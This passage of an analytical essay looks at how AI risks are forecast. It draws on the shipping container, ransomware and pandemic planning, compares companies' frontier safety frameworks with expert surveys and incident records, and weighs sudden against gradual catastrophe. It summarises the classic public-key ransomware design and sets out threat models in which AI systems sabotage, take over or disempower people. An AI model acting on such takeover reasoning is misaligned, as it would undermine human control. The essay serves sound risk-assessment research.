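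Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller (2015), in *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade*, explain why the saving was so large. Ships often spent two-thirds of their productive time in port. The paper cites a breakdown, published in 1964, of the cost of sending a truckload of medicine from Chicago to Nancy, France. Port costs made up 48.7% of the total and the ocean crossing 24.4%, so even a new ship that crossed the Atlantic for free would have saved less than a quarter of the bill.

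Some people in the industry nevertheless liked to imagine the marvellous ship. NZPA's 1964 news report *Computers May Control Ships Of Future* describes an article by a British group with large shipping interests. The group's ideas included unmanned liners as fast as express trains and submarines carrying cargo under the northern ice, though it admitted that nobody knew which would be realised.

The results of the container were less exotic. Bernhofen and colleagues compiled these figures from a study that the consultancy McKinsey published in 1972:

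| Effect in Britain and Europe | 1965 | 1970–71 |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo handled by dock labour | 1.7 tons per hour | 30 tons per hour |
| European loading ports for ships to Australia | 11 | 3 |
| Insurance on imports, Australia–Europe route | £0.24 per ton | £0.04 per ton |
| Capital tied up in goods in transit, Hamburg–Sydney | £2 per ton | £1 per ton |

The last row follows from faster delivery. Containers cut the journey between Europe and Australia from 70 days to 34. A ton of cargo was worth about £60 and capital cost about 15% a year, so the cost of capital tied up in transit fell from £1.73 a ton (60 × 0.15 × 70/365) to £0.84 (60 × 0.15 × 34/365). Sealed boxes were also harder to steal from, and theft was familiar enough on the New York piers that a joke there counted stolen Scotch as part of a docker's wages.

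Railway companies in America, Britain and France experimented with sealed shipping containers before the Second World War, but they lacked suitable cranes, and unions resisted changes to dock work. Ebel's *Evolution of the Concept and Adoption of the Marine and Intermodal Container* defines the innovation as a complete transport system, including ships, terminals, vehicles, transfer equipment and management controls. In *The Box*, Levinson likewise finds that the container's value lies in how people use it.

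For ten years that system remained mostly American. Companies chose box sizes to suit their own cargo, and other companies' equipment often couldn't handle them. An American agency settled on standard dimensions in 1961. The International Organization for Standardization adopted a set of sizes in 1964 and rules for strength and lifting in 1965. Leasing companies could then build large fleets, because any carrier could handle their boxes, and shippers no longer had to buy their own. Regular container services between America and Europe began in 1966. By 1973 about 80% of the British trade that could go in containers did, up from 20% in 1967.

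Ports had to change as well. London and Liverpool, which had handled most of Britain's trade for centuries, lost their position to Tilbury and Felixstowe. Newark and Oakland took business from New York and San Francisco. A sensible forecast in 1956 would have had to consider not just the shipping container but also cranes, dock labour, railway terminals and international committees, which had little to do with the merits of the invention.

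The large savings at the docks are much better established than the size of the effect on world trade. In the 1950s, sending goods abroad often cost 10–20% or more of their value, according to Levinson in BackStory's history broadcast *Segment from In Plain Sight*. Bernhofen and colleagues compared trade between pairs of rich countries before and after both had adopted containers, and found a cumulative increase of about 1,240% after 15 years. They advise caution about the cause, because countries didn't adopt containers at random. When they compared goods that fit into containers with goods that don't, the difference in growth was 17.4% for rich countries. Other economists have found that ocean freight rates rose between 1974 and 1984 as fuel became more expensive, and that tariff cuts mattered more than transport costs.

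Many transport analysts regarded the shipping container as a niche technology, but Levinson writes that its promoters and opponents both sensed from the beginning that it could change the world. By early 1966, Time's *Better by the Box* had reported that a ship that might otherwise spend 72 hours in port could leave after 12, and that this alone could cut the cost of ocean shipping by more than 25%. Enthusiasts told the magazine that containers would be the best change since steam replaced sails. Kahn and Wiener included "container ships" in item 12 of their list, right after large submarines.

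People failed to foresee how containers would change where factories were located. In the late 1950s the Harvard economist Benjamin Chinitz studied freight in the New York region and predicted that containers would help its industry by letting local factories ship more cheaply to the South. He thought clothing, the region's largest manufacturing sector, would be unaffected because transport costs mattered little to it. But cheap shipping let factories in Malaysia supply Manhattan's department stores for less than nearby workshops could. Many studies in the 1960s assumed that trade would continue much as before, with the same goods gradually moving into containers.

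Chinitz's forecast changed only the cost of shipping and kept the world's factories where they were. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people who judge by scenarios make this kind of mistake. An AI planner would repeat it by assuming that cheaper models will only let today's attackers carry out the same attacks for less money.

### Computer crime

Computer security is a closer comparison, because its forecasters were predicting deliberate harm. In 1991 the security writer Winn Schwartau told a committee of the US Congress that the country's poorly protected computers were an "electronic Pearl Harbor" waiting to happen. In 2002 the US Naval War College and the research firm Gartner ran a war game called "Digital Pearl Harbor", whose participants concluded that a major attack on American infrastructure would take about five years of preparation and $200 million. In 2012 Leon Panetta, then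 Secretary of Defense, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" in which attackers might derail trains carrying lethal chemicals, contaminate water supplies or shut down the power grid across much of the country.

No attack of that kind hit the United States in the decade after his speech. Meanwhile, cybercrime grew into a large and steady source of loss. Its best-known form is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key.

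Specialists had foreseen the technique. An early version, the AIDS Trojan, appeared on floppy disks in 1989 and asked victims to post $189 to a box number in Panama. It was poorly designed, because it locked and unlocked files with the same key, and anyone who took the program apart could find it. In 1996 Adam Young and Moti Yung, in *Cryptovirology*, showed how an attacker could avoid this weakness. Their method used public-key cryptography, in which one key locks data and a different one unlocks it. It has four steps:

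1. The attacker creates a pair of keys, puts the public one in a virus and keeps the private one.
2. On the victim's computer, the virus generates a fresh random key and encrypts the files with it.
3. The virus encrypts this random key with the attacker's public key, then erases the original.
4. The victim pays and sends the encrypted key to the attacker, who unlocks it with the private key and returns it.

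Taking the virus apart reveals only the public key, which cannot decrypt anything. Young and Yung built and tested a working example and suggested countermeasures. Modern ransomware uses essentially the same design.

This took 17 years to become a big business because criminals lacked a good way to collect the money. Cheques and bank transfers leave a trail, and a bank can often reverse them. Bitcoin, which appeared in 2009, let criminals collect large sums from anywhere without a bank's cooperation. CryptoLocker, which began spreading in September 2013, combined strong encryption with a demand for bitcoin or prepaid vouchers. The US Department of Justice later cited an estimate that CryptoLocker's victims paid more than $27 million in the first two months.

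In 1992 Sebastiaan von Solms and David Naccache described how a kidnapper could use untraceable electronic cash to collect a ransom without being caught. By 1996 published papers had described both the attack and the means of payment, but public warnings continued to focus on hostile states and the power grid.

The other change was a market in criminal services. Some groups now write ransomware and rent it to partners who carry out the attacks, while others break into networks and sell the access. The security company FireEye reported in 2021 that the developers of one ransomware service, DarkSide, kept 25% of small ransoms and 10% of those above $5 million. Their partners didn't need to know how to write encryption software. This market made people with modest skills more likely to succeed, as a better harness does in the hospital example.

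The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis estimated that victims paid about $220 million in ransoms in 2019, $1.25 billion in 2023 and $814 million in 2024. Ransoms are only part of the cost. In 2024 an attack on the American payment processor Change Healthcare held up payments to hospitals and pharmacies across the country. Its owner, UnitedHealth, paid a $22 million ransom and estimated the total cost for the year at about $3 billion. Less dramatic crimes cost more. For 2024, victims reported $16.6 billion in internet crime losses to the FBI, including $6.6 billion from investment fraud and $2.8 billion from schemes that use business email to redirect payments.

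The vivid warnings had some basis, even though these figures seem to support the charge that a vivid scenario distracted people from the real danger. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. In June 2017 NotPetya, malicious software that Western governments attributed to Russian military intelligence, spread from Ukraine around the world. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. Maersk, then the largest container shipping line, put its own loss at up to $300 million. The standardised, connected system that had made shipping cheap also let one infection disrupt terminals in many countries at once.

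Ordinary criminals also hit the kind of target that the warnings had described. In May 2021 DarkSide's ransomware led Colonial Pipeline to shut down the main fuel pipeline to the American East Coast for several days. The attackers had logged in through an old remote-access account protected only by a password. The company paid about $4.4 million. The attack took trivial resources compared with the 2002 war game's estimate, and it did far less damage than the game's scenario described. Planners who had expected an attack on infrastructure misjudged who would carry it out, why, and how much it would cost to mount.

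The loss figures also don't show that governments spent too much on the severe scenario. Two-factor authentication, backups and separate networks protect against both spies and extortionists, so some of the effort probably served both purposes. Warnings may also have prompted precautions that made a large attack less likely. The case does show that a threat model can describe an attack correctly and still be badly wrong about how often it will happen, if it leaves out how attackers get paid and what they can buy from each other.

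### Cases chosen in hindsight

One fair objection is that the container and ransomware were chosen as examples because they turned out to matter. In 1975 Fischhoff found that people who had been told how a historical episode ended judged that ending more likely than people who hadn't been told did. The container's success is likely to look more obvious now than it did in 1956 for the same reason.

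The University of Houston's *Inventing Modern and Creating Unexpected Future* notes that nobody at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893 saw that small electric motors would soon transform homes and workplaces, and that the fair had no cars and no hint of radio. A writer could cite the motors to argue that people overlook dull developments, or cite cars and radio to argue that they overlook spectacular ones.

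Many dull developments also turned out to matter little. In the late 1960s shipping companies invested in ships that carried loaded barges across the ocean. Time's *Barges That Cross the Ocean* reported that one company was about to put the first of 13 such ships into service, at about $21.5 million each. This seemed sensible because barges didn't need the expensive docks that containers did, but container ships became dominant and barge carriers remained a niche. Kahn and Wiener's list includes many unglamorous technologies that never became important, such as fluid amplifiers, which process signals with jets of liquid or gas instead of electricity. A planner who had given weight to every such item would have spread effort very thinly.

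A fair test would take every development, vivid or dull, that a well-informed person might have listed at the time and check how much effect each one had. Albright's study comes closest to this. In it, the dull forecasts that rested on a measured trend did well, and most others did no better than a coin toss. This gives planners some reason to track falling prices, which they can measure, but less reason to guess which new tool or standard will catch on.

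Some vivid warnings were also right, so it would be a mistake to dismiss a scenario just because it resembles a film. In September 2019, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill tens of millions of people. A month later, an exercise in New York called Event 201 used an invented coronavirus as its scenario. The World Health Organization later estimated that the Covid-19 pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths by the end of 2021.

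The details of such scenarios can still mislead. Britain had put a pandemic at the top of its list of national risks, but it planned mainly for influenza. The official inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. One would expect this error from the fault-tree experiments, since planners gave one familiar kind of pandemic most of the attention that should have gone to pandemics in general. The error is a reason to broaden the scenario rather than to worry less about pandemics.

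Warnings about nuclear weapons were also right. In June 1945, before the first test, a group of scientists led by James Franck told the American government that using the bomb would probably set off an arms race. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later. But proliferation also depended on an enabling development, the spread of civilian nuclear technology. At the meetings recorded in *Toward the Year 2000*, Kahn said experts had predicted that Atoms for Peace, the American programme to share this technology, would help more countries get the bomb. He complained that the programme's supporters had never bothered to check. Another participant, Harold Orlans, had just argued that no action could have delayed proliferation by more than a year or two.

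## Which risks AI developers' and experts' lists cover

AI developers could make a mistake like that of Britain's pandemic planners, because they test mainly for the risks in their safety frameworks. Many of these frameworks are public, so anyone can compare them with experts' rankings and records of past harm.

### What developers track

Twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks after promising to do so at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, assessed all twelve in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored each framework from 0% (no mention) to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

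Nine of the twelve companies track only two to four kinds of risk. The usual ones are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control over AI. The researchers count AI that automates AI research as part of loss of control. Most companies don't explain why they chose these risks and left out others.

The companies also promise very little about finding risks that aren't on their lists. Nine scored 0% on this criterion and the other three scored 10%. Amazon, for example, mentions that red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, may reveal new risks. OpenAI promised more in an early version of its framework, which set up a team effort to add new categories and described the existing ones as "almost certainly not exhaustive". Meta and Cohere both scored 50% on a separate criterion, about looking for new risks once a model is in use.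 Meta earned its score by planning regular threat-modelling exercises and workshops.

Another criterion, the closest to the complaint about enabling developments, is whether a company monitors changes outside its own model that affect the risk, such as attackers' abilities or the falling cost of getting dangerous work out of a model. Ten of the twelve companies scored 0% or 10%. Google DeepMind got 50% for using "model independent information" in its assessments, and Meta got 25% for acknowledging that lack of money may become less of an obstacle to misuse. Companies did little better on whether they account for improvements made after training, such as better tools. Seven scored 10% or less, while Microsoft got 50% for promising to re-test models at least every six months, partly to account for such improvements.

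Most of these companies would list the earlier example of criminals attacking a hospital's network, but few have promised to notice if the price of each attempt falls by 90%.

However, SaferAI's study scored written commitments, which are a poor measure of practice. A company may watch prices closely without having promised to, or break a promise it made. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without the usual published safety documentation, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. The researchers also left out research papers and the reports that companies publish with new models, which may contain some of the missing analysis.

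Some frameworks include price in their definition of a dangerous capability. One of Meta's threat scenarios is a model that breaks into a well-defended company network for "significantly less than" such services cost on the black market. Meta's list of catastrophic outcomes also includes widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams, which is close to a diffuse harm.

### Recent revisions

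The study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as the current one on 2 December. In that version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), four developments call for stronger safeguards:

- AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
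- AI that can replace the few experts able to develop new ones
- AI with enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely
- AI that can automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself.

Neither cyberattacks nor manipulation has its own threshold. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". That bar is much higher than the one in California's law, which is 50 deaths or serious injuries. Anthropic addresses that law's requirements in separate documents.

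The last item on the list, automated research, is itself an enabling development. Anthropic tracks it because it could make all the other threats, and more, develop very quickly. The threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if overall AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation. Developers therefore don't ignore enabling developments altogether, but the one Anthropic singles out is among the most dramatic.

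The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and to state in it the criteria it uses to choose threat models. This partly addresses the complaint that companies don't explain their choices. The argument about misaligned AI in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes the specific claim "Threat modeling is sufficient", which critics can dispute.

Anthropic also promises extra analyses between reports, but only when it has a model significantly more capable or riskier than those already analysed. A steep fall in the price of an existing model would not by itself require one, though Anthropic could take it into account in the next regular report. The policy does require Anthropic to consider outside developments in one case. If it justifies going ahead partly because other companies' models pose similar risks, it has to set out how their capabilities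 and safeguards compare with its own.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework, after an upcoming model, Astra, had approached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, cited both the evidence about Astra and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models.

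Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet the threshold. With "the right tools and access", Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's description therefore includes the harness as well as the model. Astra also shows that a frightening entry on a list can turn out to describe a real capability, although a model can have the capability without causing the harm.

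Google DeepMind's framework has become less specific about monitoring. Its second version listed information the company should use to check its safeguards after release, including attempted misuse and updated threat models. SaferAI's researchers found that the third version mentioned only "post-market monitoring".

The EU Code of Practice is broader than most of these documents. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, starting from broad types such as risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include harm to the environment, damage to democratic processes and concentration of power. Developers who sign it therefore commit to looking for risks beyond a fixed list, which their own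 frameworks scored badly on.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that company frameworks were a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. The overlap between these lists is therefore not independent confirmation that they contain the right risks. A risk that the first few companies overlooked could easily be missing from the later documents too.

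### How selection rules shape a list

OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for deciding which risks to include. A harm should be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. The earlier hospital examples, the ransomware attack and the assistant that underrates some patients' symptoms, show how such criteria work.

| Criterion | Ransomware attack | Faulty assistant |
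|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes, since criminals already attack hospitals | Yes |
| Measurable by testing the model | Yes, on practice networks | Hardly, because it takes years of patient records |
| Severe (for OpenAI, thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) | Only if the attack spreads to many hospitals | Only if many hospitals use the assistant |
| Net new | Yes, if AI makes such attacks possible at a new scale or cost | Doubtful, because doctors and older software make similar mistakes |
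| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes, the effects are immediate | No, the harm is slow and the hospital can correct it |

The last criterion could keep the assistant off the list even if it eventually caused more deaths than the attack. SaferAI's researchers criticise OpenAI and Meta for not explaining which criteria the excluded risks fail.

The criteria apply to outcomes, so enabling developments never reach this stage. A company can't rate a fall in the price of AI as severe or irremediable. The fall can affect a framework only indirectly, for example by making an existing crime cheaper to commit. A list of outcomes therefore can't show whether a company has considered price. To find out, a critic needs to look at how the company estimates the probability of each outcome.

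Rules like these make sense because sudden or permanent harm gives nobody a chance to learn from the first few cases, so safeguards have to be ready in advance. The same researchers give this as a reason to identify such risks early. With slow harm, a hospital or regulator can respond after the product is in use, but only if somebody notices the harm. Li and colleagues argued that people often don't notice harm that accumulates. A rule that leaves out reparable harm is therefore risky unless someone is keeping the records that would reveal it.

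Requiring risks to be measurable also has a practical purpose, since a threshold is of little use if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. Anthropic tests for automated research only in AI, partly because this is "more tractable to assess" than other fields. Even for AI research, though, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February 2026 that while its latest model didn't meet the threshold then in force, ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. If subjective judgement is acceptable for automated research, difficulty of measurement alone is a weak reason to leave out slow social harms.

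Cohere's framework excludes some of the most vivid scenarios. Cohere leaves out radiological and nuclear risks, as well as AI that acts autonomously or copies itself, because it considers studies of their likelihood immature and often lacking clear threat models. Selection rules therefore don't always favour catastrophic risks, and the result depends on whether a company gives more weight to how bad an outcome would be or to how well researchers have documented it.

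### What experts rank highest

The 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* considered a much longer list of 24 risks, from a taxonomy that condensed 1,725 risks in 74 earlier documents. In three rounds between September and November 2025, the experts rated the risks they knew about, read each other's answers and reasons, and could revise their own. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

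These five risks had the highest average severity if organisations and governments add no new safeguards:

| Risk | Severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
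| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The severity scores are too close together to support a ranking within the five. But the experts considered two risks that frameworks don't usually track, competition between developers and the concentration of power, about as serious as weapons and cyberattacks. Two other risks that build up gradually, environmental harm and inequality and unemployment, still had a chance of catastrophe above 10% with practical safeguards in place.

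These results support adding risks to developers' lists more than removing any. The highest chances of catastrophe in the table were for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks, the two entries closest to what developers already track.

The experts' list also consists mostly of outcomes. It has no entry for cheaper models, better harnesses or open-weight models, although its definition of the weapons risk mentions "cheaper, more effective malware". The closest entry to an enabling development is competitive dynamics, in which companies or states release unsafe systems as they race each other.

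The survey's descriptions of the risks may have affected the answers. Its definition of dangerous capabilities names eight examples, including weapons development and cyberattacks, which overlap with another entry. The experiments on unpacking suggest that people assign a higher probability to a risk described this way than to one described briefly. The survey's researchers also warn that its levels of severity may be easier to picture for security threats than for gradual social change. If so, the experts may have underrated gradual harms, though power centralisation still reached the top five.

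When experts chose their three greatest concerns from the whole list, 27% included weapons and cyberattacks, more than any other risk. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use, a fairly undramatic risk, came eighth, though it ranked only 20th for severity. This also goes against the idea that experts mainly worry about what is easy to picture. The researchers suggest that risks outside a person's own field may seem more salient, or that experts care about things the severity scale doesn't capture.

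Experts who choose to answer surveys about AI risk may be more worried about it than other experts. The survey also had no question about which risks are easiest to reduce, so a company can't work out from the results how to divide its testing budget.

### What recorded harms look like

Another way to check a list is to compare it with harm that has already happened. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared three sources. The first was 64,116 model cards from Hugging Face with sections about risk. A model card is a short document that describes a model and its limits. The second was the MIT AI Risk Repository, which then held 967 risks from 43 research and industry documents. The third was the AI Incident Database, a collection of news reports that covered 869 incidents by January 2025.

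| Kind of risk or harm | Model cards | Research | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| False or misleading information | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Most of the remaining model-card entries concerned discrimination and toxic content (44%) or technical failures and limitations (37%). These two categories also made up about half of the recorded incidents.

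These model cards include those of many individuals and small groups who share models online, so the first column shows little about how OpenAI or Anthropic chooses its threat models. Among the cards with a section on risk, 96% of those sections were exact duplicates, and most contained only an unfilled template or a pointer to another card. The low figure for malicious use therefore reflects copying and pasting more than considered decisions to dismiss that risk.

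Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of recorded incidents. In one case, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. Such fraud causes many separate losses, most far below any threshold for catastrophe, and it isn't among the categories that frameworks usually track. Rao and colleagues conclude that researchers overlook malicious use as well, but the gap is modest (17% against 22%). They sorted the entries with a language model that matched human labels 83% of the time in a check, and most of its mistakes were in three categories, including malicious use.

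The comparison also counts incidents without weighting them by severity. A warehouse robot bursting a can of bear spray and injuring workers counts the same as an image search in which the first female "CEO" was a Barbie doll. An engineered pandemic would add one incident to the database. A database of news reports is likely to miss slow harm, too. Rao and colleagues argue that systemic effects take longer to appear and are harder to trace, and they regard researchers' greater attention to these effects as forward-looking.

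The incident record can therefore show that fraud deserves more attention than it gets, but it can't justify paying less attention to weapons. It also ends before the most capable recent models appeared, so it doesn't cover what people have done with them.

### Bias, a narrow remit or other policies

An incomplete list doesn't prove bad judgment about the risks. Companies wrote their frontier safety frameworks to deal with catastrophic risks, so nobody should expect them to cover every concern about AI. Anthropic states that its policy covers only the catastrophic risks it prioritizes, and that its Usage Policy and its research on AI's effects on society address other concerns.

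These other policies don't necessarily give the same protection. A usage policy sets rules for customers, so a company can use it to close a fraudster's account. It does little about the hospital's faulty assistant, because the doctors using the assistant aren't breaking any rules. Research on social effects might find the problem, but the company isn't obliged to act on the findings unless it has decided in advance how it would respond.

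On a scale of responsibility from 1 to 5, experts in the *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* survey gave developers of general-purpose AI a median of 4 or 5 for nearly all of the 24 risks, including many that frameworks leave out. They gave governments and regulators similar scores. But the researchers point out that safeguards in a model can't prevent wealth and power from becoming concentrated, and that this is a matter for competition policy and labour protections. OpenAI doesn't need a test for power centralisation if a competition authority is dealing with it effectively, but none of these studies examined whether one is.

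If developers chose risks because they were vivid, vividness should predict which risks appear in their frameworks better than experts' severity ratings do. The experts' top five risks fit this pattern to some extent, because frameworks usually omit competition and power centralisation, which are hard to picture as single events. But these two risks are also hard to measure and largely outside any one company's control, so developers would probably omit them even without any bias.

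Competition influences the frameworks even though they don't list it as a risk. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Anthropic thus treats competition, the experts' second risk, as a reason to limit what it promises, but its policy has no threshold for it.

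A narrow remit is a poor reason to ignore outside changes, because they alter the probability of the cyberattacks and weapons that developers have chosen to track. The low scores fit Tversky and Kahneman's suggestion that people imagine a sequence of events but assume that background conditions stay the same. A simpler possible explanation is that a company can easily test its own model but can't easily measure a criminal's budget.

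## The arguments for sudden and for gradual catastrophe scenarios

Practical limits explain part of what developers leave off their lists. Some omissions may also occur because people have too narrow an idea of how an AI catastrophe would happen. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh suspects that many people who debate AI safety think this narrowly. The argument relies on a distinction between sudden and gradual routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

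### Small harms that add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a "decisive" hypothesis from an "accumulative" one. On the decisive hypothesis, one abrupt, large-scale event causes the catastrophe, typically because a superintelligent AI pursues a goal that conflicts with human survival. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken markets, governments and public trust over many years, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which society can't recover. The trigger may be fairly modest, because by then a failure in one system spreads to others, whose failures make the first one worse.

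Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated news has made rational public debate almost impossible, and people under constant surveillance have learned to censor themselves. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust what they hear, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

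The story is as vivid as any takeover scenario, with a date, concrete detail and a recognisable final event. Someone who looked only at the last week would call it a cyberattack, a threat most developers already list. One threat model can therefore cover gradual harm followed by sudden harm. Testing whether a model can attack a power grid helps a developer prepare for the trigger, but it doesn't address the conditions that turn a blackout into a collapse.

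Kasirzadeh considers the objection that many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is much more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed when it disrupted economies everywhere. Covid-19 is evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but not that the world would fail to recover. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites an argument that a collapse with no later recovery is possible but extremely unlikely. Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the accumulated harm is catastrophic but not existential. That version needs much less evidence, and a planner could accept it while rejecting the stronger one.

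*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) explains in more detail why separate harms might combine. The model has three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, these will interact to do much more damage than they would separately, and the combined damage will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. The second claim depends mainly on harms that reduce society's ability to deal with other harms. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest and weaken governments. Repeated emergencies can exhaust institutions, as Covid-19 did when it left British health services with little spare capacity. Rich people can buy protection, for instance by using private hospitals, so they have less reason to fix the problem. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problem is. In the earlier example of ransomware at a hospital, more patients would die if other emergencies had already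 filled nearby hospitals.

Bales also argues that such a polycrisis would make an AI takeover more plausible. People might already have handed much of their power to AI systems, and a divided society would be slower to notice an attempted takeover and organise against it. An AI could then succeed with less skill than it would need today. If this is right, planners who neglect gradual harm will also underestimate how likely the vivid takeover scenario is.

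Bales claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to examine, much as NASA studies ways a mission could fail without predicting that it will. He deliberately leaves out good outcomes, such as AI helping defenders more than hackers, and interactions that reduce harm, such as an accident that leads to better regulation. This is a fair way to choose scenarios for a portfolio, but it can't show how much weight a polycrisis should have.

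### Losing influence without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a route to catastrophe that needs no triggering event. It starts by observing that economies and governments serve people reasonably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also, less obviously, because these systems need human work. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them reasonably healthy and content.

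Suppose AI can do almost all of this work better or more cheaply. A company that keeps its staff loses business to competitors that don't. Income no longer goes mainly to workers, so businesses focus less on what people want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens, and companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of further automation. In the milder outcome, people stay well off but lose their influence over where the economy is going. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs.

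A gradual catastrophe does not require an AI system to rebel or a model to suddenly become much more capable. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent one.

Enabling developments are central to the argument for gradual disempowerment. In this argument, employers replace workers because they can copy an AI for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Bales similarly expects organisations to hand tasks to AI that is no better than a person but is cheaper or faster. Gradual disempowerment is hard to explain without considering prices, although a rogue superintelligence can be described without them.

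The Trajectory Neglect Thesis is more modest, because it concerns harm from everyday use and doesn't depend on an existential catastrophe. Li and colleagues give three reasons why such harm is hard to see, which they label salience, attribution and measurement. Salience affects who takes responsibility for a harm as well as who notices it. If a model gives a dangerous answer, an engineer can reproduce it and assign it to a team, but no one is obviously responsible for a slow change in users' judgement. Attribution is difficult because when someone grows more isolated while using a chatbot, the chatbot may be causing the isolation, the isolation may be causing the use, or both. Measurement is difficult partly because averages can hide opposite effects. In one study of adolescents that the paper cites, social media use was associated with better well-being for some, worse well-being for others,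 and little or no difference for the rest.

Li and colleagues conclude that a developer who finds no unacceptable answers in a sample hasn't shown that the system is safe for years of use. This is hard to dispute, but the three difficulties would look the same if the harm didn't exist, since a nonexistent effect is also inconspicuous and hard to measure.

### Whether people would push back

*Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique published in August 2026, argues that the mechanisms described by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues contain only feedback that makes matters worse. People appear in them as onlookers, although history suggests that they resist. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers did the same in the early 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on AI. Differences between countries also make a uniform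 worldwide decline less likely, since the European Union's labour protections and the Chinese state's control over its economy could both slow or redirect the changes. Warnings about disempowerment could even prevent it if they lead enough people to act.

The missing feedback could matter a great deal. In an example with invented numbers, AI-related disruption that grows by 10% a year with no response is 6.7 times as large after 20 years. If laws, strikes and repairs remove 8% of it each year, it grows by only 27% over the whole period, and if they remove 10%, it shrinks by 18%. The gradual scenarios assume that harm grows faster than the response reduces it, but neither account measures either rate.

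The critique somewhat overstates how passive people are in these accounts. Kasirzadeh's story includes protests and riots, and the paper describes citizens resisting surveillance, though the government responds with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues consider why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, and answer that losing influence in one area weakens resistance in the others. Strikes, for example, work because employers need the strikers. If AI can do their jobs, the strikers lose this power, so past successful strikes are limited evidence about such a future. The machine-breakers are weak evidence too, because the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived, by the critique's own account.

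The critique's argument about timing is stronger. People would begin to resist while employers and governments still depended on them, so anyone proposing a gradual scenario has to explain why this early resistance fails. Competition explains it well for a single company, which can't afford to keep expensive staff if its rivals don't, but less well for a group of rich countries that could protect their own markets.

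The critique therefore gives planners good reason to doubt a smooth, worldwide decline, but not to stop planning for gradual harm. By its own account, events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupts them, and some futures may end in disempowerment anyway. Resistance could also turn violent, which would replace one harm with another. The critique's objection also applies to takeover stories in which the AI makes brilliant plans and nobody defends against them.

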